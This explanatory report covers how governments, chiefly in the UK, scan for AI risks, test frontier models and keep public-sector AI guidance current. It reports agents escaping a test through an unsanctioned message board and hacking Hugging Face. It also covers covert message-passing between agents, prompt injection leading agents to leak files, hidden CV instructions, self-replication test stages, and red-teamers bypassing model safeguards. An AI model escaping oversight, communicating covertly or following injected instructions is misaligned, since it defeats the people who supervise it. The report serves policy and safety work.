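# How governments scan for AI safety risks and keep public-sector AI ethics guidance current

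## What horizon scanning is and how it connects to AI guidance for public servants

Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of developments that could matter to policy. Governments have used it for decades on subjects such as epidemics and farming, and several now use it on artificial intelligence. Many of the same governments also write AI ethics guidance, which is official advice to public servants on using AI lawfully, fairly and safely. This guidance is binding only where its text states so. Different offices usually do the two jobs, for different readers. But the people who write the guidance need to know what AI can currently do, and that changes so fast that advice can be wrong within a year.

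Scanners look for signals, which are individual pieces of evidence, such as a test result, a paper or an incident, that a new risk may be emerging. In spring 2023, for instance, a hobbyist program called AutoGPT let a language model set itself tasks and carry them out in a loop, without a person typing each instruction. It often got stuck repeating the same steps, but a government scanner would still have had reason to record it, because it showed that people were trying hard to build AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision.

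### Scanning and the work next to it

Officials use "horizon scanning" loosely, sometimes for anything to do with the future. AI agents that take actions their users didn't ask for are a good example for showing how horizon scanning differs from related work.

Horizon scanning starts without a specific question. For example, a scanner reading about AutoGPT might note that software has begun to give itself instructions, and ask who in government should care. Most such notes lead nowhere, but a team that never follows a dead end is probably searching too narrowly.

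Forecasting requires a precise question, such as whether an AI agent will break into an outside company's computers before the end of 2026. The forecaster gives a probability, which can later be compared with the outcome. In this example, an agent did break in. Forecasting doesn't help with events that nobody has thought to ask about.

Monitoring means following something the government already cares about. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). To produce a figure like that, someone has to define a category and count what falls within it, so anything outside the category goes uncounted.

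In risk assessment, officials judge how likely and how serious a known risk is. Project teams using the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. This is workable for an agent that a department wants to try on its own case files. For anything really new, the scores depend heavily on judgement, and the toolkit acknowledges that AI projects lack the historical data that would normally support an estimate.

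Officials also use scenarios, which each describe one plausible future, to test policies rather than to make predictions. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers on science, published five for AI in July 2026. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reported that they range from progress slowing down to progress taking off. A policy on AI agents that works only if progress slows is weak, even if a slowdown is likely.

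Foresight is the umbrella term for thinking systematically about possible futures, and horizon scanning is one part of it. A good signal from scanning can feed all the other activities: it can suggest a forecasting question, become something to count, or supply material for a scenario. It can also end up on a risk register, a maintained list of risks with their likelihood, impact, owner and planned response. By then it is largely outside the scope of horizon scanning. For example, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written parliamentary answer from February, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis confirmed that the British government's AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios, in which agents slip out of human control.

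### Before AI

Britain's horizon scanning grew out of science policy. A 1993 white paper, *Realising Our Potential*, led to a Technology Foresight Programme the following year, in which panels of scientists and business people looked for promising technologies and markets more than for dangers. In the mid-2000s the government added a Horizon Scanning Centre with a much broader brief. In 2014, after a review by Jon Day, then chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, it merged the separate scanning teams of the Cabinet Office and GO-Science.

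Singapore's horizon scanning grew out of defence planning. Its Ministry of Defence took up scenario planning in the 1980s, borrowing from the oil company Shell, and in 1995 the government set up a Scenario Planning Office under the prime minister. The discovery of a terrorist plot in 2001 and the SARS epidemic in 2003 surprised the government and showed that scenarios were not enough. In 2004 it launched the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme, which gave analysts in different agencies shared software for searching large amounts of text for faint patterns. A Centre for Strategic Futures followed in 2009.

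Britain's AI work now draws on both the scientific and security traditions. GO-Science continues the scientific tradition, while the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, is closer to the security tradition. As of June 2026, AISI's interim director was a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

### Warnings for the country, guidance for officials

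For AI, this work should help produce warnings to ministers about safety risks and guidance for officials who use AI in their own work. The warnings cover possible serious harm from an AI system's misuse, malfunction or escape from human control, and they concern the whole country, whoever runs the system. The guidance is for officials such as a caseworker who wants letters summarised or a team buying a fraud-detection tool. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (February 2025) is an example. Ministers promised both kinds of work, as separate actions, in the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021).

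Guidance goes out of date because every rule in it rests on some assumption about what the technology does. Suppose the guidance tells officials to read an AI system's output before acting on it. This works well with a chatbot that drafts a letter, since one person can read the one output. An agent with the same job might open the case file, query another department's database, send the letter and update the record before the official sees anything. The official has followed the rule but can read the output only after the agent has acted. To fix the rule, the people who write the guidance need to know that agents can do this, preferably before departments start buying them. They are unlikely to learn it from their own work, because the evidence appears first in tests of new models, in research and in accidents elsewhere.

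The UK government's toolkit calls for each project team to keep reassessing its own system for as long as it is in use, because technical capabilities and the law keep changing, new risks appear, and risk treatments that once worked become less effective. Someone other than the project teams has to reassess the guidance itself.

Scanning helps keep guidance current when changes are unscheduled. Guidance also goes out of date when Parliament passes a law or a department changes its name, but an editor with a calendar can keep up with those changes.

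Separate teams do the two jobs partly because the work requires different skills. Testing a new model for dangerous abilities takes machine-learning specialists and early access to the model, while writing usable advice takes people who know equality law, data protection, procurement and the day-to-day running of a public service. Another reason is secrecy. A warning may rest on confidential information from a company or an intelligence agency, but guidance is of little use unless thousands of officials can read it.

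In Britain the division also goes back to a particular decision. The Frontier AI Taskforce, set up in 2023, was meant both to research AI safety and to find new public-sector uses of AI. When the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November (the present AISI), the safety research went to the new institute and the public-sector work stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), as Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023). A reasonable argument for this split is that people whose job is to get officials using AI may be slow to raise an alarm about it. The drawback is that guidance writers learn what the testers find only if somebody tells them.

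### The chain from signal to changed practice

Governments detect a signal, assess it, make a decision or revise guidance, put that into use, and check the result. Events in Britain in late 2026 show most of these steps.

The signal came in July, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, described the incident in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

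The next step is assessment, which means judging whether the event was a one-off or the first of many, and what it would mean at home. Onwurah's letter of 4 September was largely a demand for this step. Onwurah asked what the government had concluded about its AI safety framework, whether the reporting requirements were adequate, and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Since loss of control was already on the risk register, the government had to revise an existing judgement, which should be quicker than forming a new one.

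The next step is to decide what to do. On 12 October, Narayan announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to Parliament, that officials were drawing up plans for how government should respond when agents cause serious harm. He was also considering how a cyber security bill then before the House of Lords could help identify and report near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) justifies separate plans on the grounds that an incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. Narayan doesn't mention Hugging Face in the statement, so the link to July is inferred from the timing and subject.

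The link is much firmer for what happened in November. AISI's directors sent Burnham a warning, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The next day, he quoted to MPs its conclusion that AI capabilities could, on the current course, outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times reported that the directors called themselves "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham acted despite their uncertainty. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published the day he spoke to MPs, announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and called for international agreement on four guardrails covering human control, openness about risks, independent checking and public benefit. An early warning loses most of its value if a government waits for its advisers to be sure. Still, nobody yet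 knows what rules will come from the committee or the call for agreement.

The same signal can also lead to revised guidance. After an incident like July's, guidance writers might tell departments to restrict which systems an agent's account can reach, or to keep a record of its actions that a person can follow. A department then deploys an agent and either applies the advice or does not. Finally, someone checks whether the department followed the advice and whether it helped. The findings, especially near misses, should return to the start of the process as new signals. The UK government's toolkit provides a modest route for this. The Government Digital Service (GDS) encourages, but does not require, departments to keep a central log of their AI risks and share it with GDS and the central AI risk team, known as CAIRF.

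### Who does what in the UK

Until July 2026 the main bodies in this chain all belonged to DSIT. On 22 July the new Burnham government announced, in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, that it would share out DSIT's functions among other departments. The map now looks like this:

| Body | Main part in the chain | Department after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science (GO-Science) | Foresight and scenarios | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
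| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests of advanced models, warnings to ministers | Cabinet Office |
| Central AI risk team (CAIRF) | AI risk register | Probably Cabinet Office |
| Government Digital Service (GDS) | Guidance and digital services | Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Prime Minister's AI Taskforce | AI strategy, public-sector adoption | Cabinet Office |

The official entry for the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), updated on 4 August, lists the business and science department as the office's parent.

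The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its staff test leading systems before and after release and brief policymakers in Britain and allied countries. They depend on others for access to unreleased models. Narayan told Parliament that ministers and officials had spent weeks working with AI companies and the US government to keep that access. The July fact sheet listed AISI's new home as the Cabinet Office. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) listed it as the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The two are consistent because that new office combines 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. At the end of November, the footer under the directors' letter to Burnham on AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT.

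It is less clear where the Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF) now sits. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* describes a team set up to assess and monitor AI risks across all sectors. In a 2024 answer on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records, DSIT named CAIRF as owner of the AI risk register. CAIRF runs the process for identifying and assessing risks, while the departments and regulators that own each risk share the work of reducing it. The July fact sheet does not mention CAIRF. It most likely moved to the Cabinet Office, but that is a guess based on the transfer of responsibility for AI strategy and AISI there.

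GDS moved to the culture department, while the Cabinet Office took charge of AI adoption in the civil service. As a result, the people who wrote to departments about logging their AI risks now work in a different department from those urging departments to use more AI.

The AI Taskforce, which sits in the prime minister's new office, does much of that urging. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, was government chief scientific adviser and head of GO-Science from 2018 to 2023. He reports directly to Burnham, while the Taskforce reports to the cabinet secretary and Narayan. In July the Cabinet Office gave the Taskforce a remit of growth and better public services. By October Narayan was describing it as also leading the wider work on resilience to AI risks, so the same unit now promotes AI and prepares for its failures. The Taskforce has some safety expertise of its own. Jade Leung, formerly AISI's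 chief technology officer, became both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the break-up, arguing that DSIT had only just recovered from an earlier reorganisation and that moving responsibilities again would create uncertainty and disrupt its focus. Government publications show a small example of this uncertainty. The October announcements on agents came from the Cabinet Office, with the culture department as a partner, in line with the new division of responsibilities. But the risk toolkit, which the UK government published on 8 September, seven weeks after announcing the end of DSIT, still has departments sharing their AI risks with DSIT's "Central AI Risk Toolkit Team", a garbled version of CAIRF's name.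 An official who needed to report a problem with an agent that month would have had to work out where to send the report.

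## How governments collect early signs of new AI risks

Governments receive some signals without asking, for example when an official reports that an AI agent has misbehaved. They have to search for the rest. Managers do this informally by following the trade press and considering what each story could mean for them. Larger organisations in fast-changing fields tend to search systematically, and *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual stages. Public health has much more experience with this than AI policy does, and the same procedure works for AI with little change.

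### A scan, step by step

A unit of four officials might start by limiting its scan to the risks that AI agents pose to public services over the next three years. That is about as far ahead as anyone can hope to see in AI, though it would be a short horizon for a forestry scan. Choosing whose harms count is a value judgement, so Miles and colleagues put human judgement at the centre of this stage. The unit also decides who will receive its findings and whether it can send urgent warnings between regular reports.

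The government then lists the sources where evidence would show up first. For a new disease, those might be emergency-department visits or dead birds. For AI agents, they include research papers, the safety documents that companies publish with new models, government tests of those models, hobbyist forums, security bulletins, court cases and complaints from the public. Much of this material is unusable in raw form. For example, fifty angry posts about a council's chatbot become a signal only when someone works out that they describe the same fault.

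Analysts filter out most of the material collected. A "weak signal" leaves it unclear what is changing or by how much, and it looks a lot like noise. Analysts rarely issue a warning over a single anomaly, and if it is a striking one they start to doubt the data. They look for a second source, but it may be just as ambiguous, and sometimes they can reach a conclusion only after evidence has slowly accumulated. With AI, they also have to check that the second source is independent, since one company's press release can lead to a hundred articles. They must also avoid discarding "wild cards", which are improbable developments that would have a large impact.

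Next the unit groups the remaining items. A paper on agents that hide their reasoning, a bank's security bulletin and a complaint about a booking assistant might all be signs of one development that none of them would have revealed alone, or they might be unrelated. If the unit keeps the original items attached to each group, a later reader can check whether they belong together.

Experts then score the groups, and the unit writes its report, which should tell readers what the unit thinks is happening, how good the evidence is and how soon they have to act. After that the unit starts again, ideally by checking its last list to see which signals grew, which faded and what it missed. This review is dull and easy to skip, but without it nobody finds out whether the filter works.

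### Scoring signals with a Delphi panel

The Delphi method collects experts' scores in repeated anonymous rounds, so that the most senior or talkative don't sway the rest, as they would if the unit's experts met around a table. Each expert scores the signals alone and gives reasons. An organiser then sends everyone the group's median score, the spread of scores and the reasons, without names. The experts score again, revising their scores if they wish, and the organiser stops when the scores settle, often after two or three rounds.

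Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the method at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in the early 1950s. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The experts' first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final answers from about 170 to 360.

In this invented AI example, five experts score five signals from 1 to 5 for novelty (how little the government already knows about the signal), likelihood (of reaching public services within three years) and impact (how much harm it would do there). For each signal, the organiser takes the median (middle) score on each criterion and adds the three medians together. The individual scores in the table come from the second round.

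| Invented signal | Novelty | Likelihood | Impact | Total, round 2 | Total, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in a company's test pass messages through a file nobody told them to use | 5 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 12 |
| Callers use cloned voices to get into other people's benefit accounts | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| A paper reports that a small model on a laptop can find software flaws | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
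| Job applicants hide instructions in CVs to fool screening software | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| A council chatbot gives out the wrong bin-collection days | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

In the first round, the experts scored the likelihood of the message-passing agents 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5, a median of 2. The expert who gave the 5 then explained that the same behaviour had appeared in two unrelated systems. In the second round, the scores were 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, a median of 3. For the laptop model, the median likelihood fell from 4 to 2 after someone pointed out that the flaws in the paper were old and already described online.

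Without the points for novelty, cloned voices would rank first, with 9 points to the agents' 8. But a fraud team already deals with cloned voices, and a scan is meant to find risks that nobody is dealing with. The totals also don't show how much the experts disagreed. After two rounds, their scores for the agents still ranged from 2 to 5, so a careful organiser reports the spread alongside the median.

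Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in 1999 and found that it mostly beat ordinary meetings. But experts can agree and still be wrong. They may drift towards the middle just to get finished, and anonymity won't help if they all read the same newsletters. Conservation scientists led by William Sutherland at Cambridge have used a version of Delphi every year since about 2010 to pick 15 emerging issues. They also worry that scorers get tired, so they give different scorers the list in different orders to avoid the same items always coming last.

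### Singapore, the Netherlands and the EU

Permanent scans differ a good deal in how often they report and who gets to read the results.

| Scan | How often | Main sources | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures and scanning programme | Continuously, with public essays every couple of years | Text-search software, workshops, outside thinkers | Mostly internal advice |
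| Dutch data protection authority's report on AI and algorithms | Twice a year | Supervision, research, individual cases | A public report, plus separate warnings |
| European Data Protection Supervisor's TechSonar | Once a year | Trends that staff collect and discuss | A public report on five or six technologies |

Singapore's scanning covers anything that might surprise the government, with AI as one subject among many. The Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme is part of the national security secretariat, and the Centre for Strategic Futures is part of the Prime Minister's Office. The Centre's small staff train officials in foresight, invite outside thinkers and take emerging issues directly to senior civil servants from across the ministries, who can act on them. Outsiders see little of the Centre's work beyond *Foresight*, an occasional volume of essays, so they can't judge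 how early it spotted AI agents, if it did.

The Dutch scan is much easier to check. Staff in the data protection authority (AP) directorate that coordinates algorithm supervision write the report and choose a theme to study closely in each edition. The fifth edition, from 15 July 2025, focused on emotion recognition, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands*. The theme of the sixth, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), is recruitment, where employers and applicants are both using much more AI. Waag's *Rapportage AI en Algoritmes Nederland (RAN)*, a short guide for people who advise clients, also mentions an "AI-Impactbarometer" and cases such as OxRec, a tool for predicting reoffending.

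MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026) reported in March that the AP, in the sixth edition, found that AI risks had increased and was concerned about the lack of progress on supervision and standards. The AP also found that organisations often label AI systems as mere algorithms, which makes scanning harder because mislabelled systems are left out of any count of AI systems.

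Regular reports can flag new risks early, but the process of responding to them can be too slow for a technology like AI agents. By February 2025, the AP's summary of an earlier edition, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *In het kort*, already named AI agents as an added complexity that made control both more important and harder. A parliamentary committee waited until April to ask the government for its response to the edition of 12 February. The reply, Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), came from a caretaker government on 21 August, six months after that edition.

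The AP moved faster the next year, issuing a separate warning about OpenClaw, an experimental assistant that people connect to their own apps and accounts. OpenClaw was spreading quickly in early 2026. The Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house, published a ministerial answer that dates the warning to 12 February, and 1848, a service that tracks Dutch parliamentary papers, has a copy. In the answer, the government cited the warning and added that it can become unclear who is responsible for what an assistant does. A scan of AI probably needs a channel for urgent warnings like this one alongside its regular report.

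TechSonar is a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The Supervisor's technologists collect candidate trends, a mixed group that includes lawyers discusses them, and the report describes how each chosen technology might help or harm data protection. The 2025–2026 edition covered agentic AI, AI companions and coding assistants. This coverage came later than the Dutch coverage, but the format is useful to guidance writers because it gives them a few pages on each technology in language a lawyer can use.

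Data protection bodies run both European scans, so they look for risks within their remit, such as a hiring tool that misuses personal data. Somebody else has to watch for risks outside it, such as an AI system that helps someone make a pathogen.

### The International AI Safety Report

Few governments have the resources to review all the research on advanced AI, and there would be little point in 30 of them doing it separately. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, reviews this research for all of them. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed evidence that appeared before December 2025.

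Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. Subject specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The nominees give only technical feedback. The writers have full discretion over the content and do not recommend policies. Staff from Britain's AISI and from Mila, a Montreal research institute, run the secretariat.

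The International AI Safety Report covers eight "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, whether or not they have already caused harm. These are AI-generated content in crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and threats to human autonomy. The first edition, in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. These were dropped after consultation, partly to avoid duplicating other work, such as that of a new UN scientific panel. The narrower scope suits people who warn ministers better than people who write guidance, because a caseworker's manager will ask about bias and privacy.

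Bengio and colleagues want to help policymakers with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

Suppose a department learns that hidden instructions in a document can trick an AI agent into sending files to a stranger. It could forbid agents to open outside documents, but it would lose most of their usefulness because of two laboratory demonstrations. Or it could wait for a real case, which might involve thousands of leaked files. The choice is less stark when a measure is easy to reverse. Keeping a record of what agents do takes little effort, and the department can stop if the record proves useless. It also produces evidence, which waiting often doesn't,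 because some facts about AI emerge only when someone runs a test or requires a report.

An annual review can also go out of date between editions. In February Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December agents were often finishing tasks that take a person a day or more. The February review also judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control with no clear way to regain it. July's escape by OpenAI agents was far less serious than that, but it would have surprised anyone relying on the February text alone. The team published two short updates between editions in autumn 2025, which is probably the right approach.

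### Incident reports

Scans and reviews rely heavily on research. Incidents are also useful because they show what has gone wrong, or nearly has, in real use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor that uses software to find news articles about AI incidents around the world and group those about the same event. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and a hazard as one in which it plausibly could.

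The monitor is quick and covers many countries, but it only counts what journalists write about. It will include a deepfake of a film star but may miss a benefits system that misjudges claims for a year without attracting attention. A rise in the monthly count could mean more harm or just more reporters covering AI, so people scanning for risks probably learn more from reading individual entries than from the trend.

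Legal duties can reach events that never make the news. These are some of the main ones:

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The developer | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority | Within 15 days, sooner for deaths or disrupted infrastructure |
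| California's frontier AI law | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still before Parliament | Regulated organisations | Significant cyber incidents | Their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre | First notice within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 |

The EU had planned to start the duty for high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone it. California's law took effect in January 2026.

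Most of these duties begin only after harm has happened. Near misses are better for early warning because they are more common and nobody has to get hurt first. Aviation has long used reports of them. NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for American pilots since 1976, and because NASA isn't the regulator, pilots can admit mistakes with less fear of punishment. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers some near misses. It includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, even when nobody is harmed, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

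In Britain, the opposition proposed the idea first. On 5 February 2026, Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, moved an amendment to the cyber bill's clause on incident reporting. The amendment, reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), referred to AI failures of a kind new to the sector, including those whose effects someone had prevented. Eight months later, Narayan was still considering the idea.

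The UK government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment should help officials understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Regulations and a consultation with industry still have to follow. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill returns to the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

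The bill would also require organisations to report significant incidents that affect a system's security without disrupting the service, which would cover some near misses. But it regulates services such as data centres and IT providers, so an AI developer whose agent escaped a test environment would probably not have to report it unless the developer also ran one of those services. In early December Britain still had no general duty to report an AI near miss.

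### Using AI to scan for AI risks

Much of a scanner's work is reading, which AI tools can help with. They do best with a clear target. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, describes how the Australian state of Victoria used software to monitor symptoms and patient details across its hospitals, and within four months had identified and addressed six public health problems. Software flaws are also a clear target. Narayan told Parliament in October that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in code from 18 departments. A person can check each reported vulnerability, but it is much harder to check whether an odd paper about AI agents is an early sign of a new risk.

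Miles and colleagues see some use for AI at every stage of a scan, though least in setting the scope. Machine learning can detect anomalies in large datasets, and chatbots can find and summarise documents. The researchers want people to review the output to remove fabrications and fit it to the organisation's needs. In 2024 they asked Microsoft's Copilot which types of weak signal give early warning of an outbreak, and then which signals might predict spread beyond the first outbreak. The second answer was practically identical to the first.

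Models have improved a lot since then, and fabrication is a smaller worry. The sameness may be harder to fix. A language model is trained on what people have already written, so if a scanner asks it for emerging risks, it will probably list ones already under discussion. Scanners might do better to use one to search a wide range of sources and flag anything that doesn't fit their existing groups.

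AI may also help with scoring. Pérez-Ortiz cites research in which people forecast 23% more accurately with a language model's help, though she notes that other studies reached more cautious conclusions. She thinks AI should support policymakers' judgement without replacing it. She also warns that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts by influencing markets or decision-makers, a danger that would apply to human forecasters as well.

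### How scans go wrong

Real warnings are rare, so even a good filter lets through mostly false alarms. For example, if 10 of 1,000 items point to a real risk, a filter that catches nine of them and wrongly passes 5% of the others will send up 9 real signals and about 50 false ones. A minister who acted on all of them would be wrong more than four times out of five. A stricter filter would cut the false alarms but also miss some of the nine real signals. It usually makes more sense to start with a small step, such as calling a specialist, and save major decisions for the signals that still look real afterwards. Too many alarms also tire readers, who eventually stop opening the reports.

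Fashion can skew a scan before scoring begins by influencing which subjects are considered. The November 2022 edition of TechSonar included the metaverse, on which companies were then spending billions, but had no entry on large language models, which were already publicly known. ChatGPT came out the same month. The next edition covered language models, but by then their importance was widely recognized. Many others also bet on the metaverse, but a scan ought to look beyond the most popular subjects. Interest in AI agents could be crowding out another subject in the same way now. Scanners could reserve a few places on each list for subjects that are getting no attention.

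Governments cannot learn what only companies know by scanning public sources. A developer sees how its models behave in training and internal use long before anyone outside does, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, but most such risk management is still voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed the International AI Safety Report, but that doesn't oblige them to share what they know. Governments can compel some disclosure and protect employees who speak up, as California's law does. They can also test the models themselves if the companies give them access.

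## How government institutes test new AI models for warning signs

A government that tests a new model before its release may learn about a dangerous ability while there is still time to prepare. The main tool is the capability evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do, including dangerous things. Testers give the same tasks to successive models, and if the scores keep rising, the government has some warning of abilities that no model has yet.

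Since November 2023, Britain's AISI has tested frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

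### How a test works

Testers first need access to the model. Companies usually keep the model itself and let AISI send it instructions through a software connection. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute sometimes gets access before the public does, or gets a version with different safeguards, which are the measures companies use to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. American developers frequently give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This is useful because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and somebody may later find a way past the refusal.

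The testers then choose which abilities to look for, often by working backwards from a harm. For example, to spread copies of itself across the internet, a model would need to get money and computing power, install itself on new machines and keep its access to them. AISI turned these stages into 20 tests, such as buying computing time from a cloud provider. By summer 2025 the best models were good at simplified versions of the early stages and poor at the later ones. Testing the stages separately gives early warning because a model can pass several tests long before it could complete the whole process.

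Some tests are sets of questions that software can mark. Others have an AI agent try to break into a mock computer network without guidance. The most expensive tests involve people. AISI gives some volunteers an AI model and others only the internet, then compares how well they do. More realistic tests tend to cost more, so AISI runs the cheap ones widely but can't run the rest on every model.

Models give different answers on different tries, so AISI normally repeats each task ten times. A model that succeeds three times out of ten scores 0.3 on that task, and its overall score is the average across tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, AISI divides the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. If a model scores 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 on four tasks, its average is 35%, with a standard error of about 23 percentage points, which makes the estimate nearly useless.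 With 100 tasks and the same spread of scores, the standard error would be about 4.5 points.

The result also depends on how hard the testers try. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and break a job into steps. AISI spent two weeks improving one scaffold, and the same model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the better scaffold, the model also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the text processing it needed with the ordinary one. Criminals can improve scaffolds too, and can spend more than two weeks doing it. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

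AISI reports its results to the company, which can fix weaknesses, and to officials. Until December 2025, it shared results mostly with those two groups, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI brings in specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, and its agreements with companies allow testing in classified settings.

Tests show what a model can do but not how people use it. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* describes a separate team at the institute that monitors AI use in different settings and sends risk assessments to the government. One of the team's first subjects was overreliance on AI for critical decisions, and it also tracks unapproved uses. Both subjects are more relevant to people who write guidance for officials than tests of hacking skills are.

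### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The first public summary of all this testing appeared on 18 December 2025, the date on the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It covers more than 30 systems, without naming them, and models released up to October 2025. These are some of the main results:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50% success, 2025 |
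| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below the experts' score, 2022 | Up to 60% above it, 2025 |

In the last row, a model that did 60% better than experts got only about 61% on the biology questions, because experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%.

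AISI's work with volunteers is probably more informative about real danger. People without a scientific background tried to write a workable plan for a virology procedure. Those with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of success of those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Their chance of success was higher by a smaller factor. For example, if a hypothetical 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34% of the AI group did. A would-be attacker would also need more than a written plan.

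To test safeguards, AISI's experts pose as attackers and try to get answers that the company's rules forbid. They have succeeded with every system they have tested, but one took about ten minutes and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against especially well, and AISI found much less progress in other areas. A model's capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack, and the effort the company put into defending it seemed to matter most.

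Companies can't take back a model once anyone can download it, and users can easily remove its safeguards. Using outside data, AISI estimated that freely available models were four to eight months behind the best private ones. This gives officials a rough idea of how much time they have. If a private model shows a worrying ability in January, a freely available model that nobody can supervise might have it by the summer.

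In the same report, AISI also examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let AI agents take actions such as transferring assets, whereas earlier tools mostly let them read and analyse data. A finance department whose rules assumed that AI only drafts and advises would have had good reason to review them.

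AISI acknowledges several limits to its tests. A model may do worse in the real world than in a controlled test because of cost, delay or difficulty integrating it with other systems. It may also do better, since AISI often can't retrain models for a task and doesn't always build the best scaffold. AISI also warns against treating the results as a forecast. It withholds the details of its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse, which is sensible, but outsiders largely have to trust those results.

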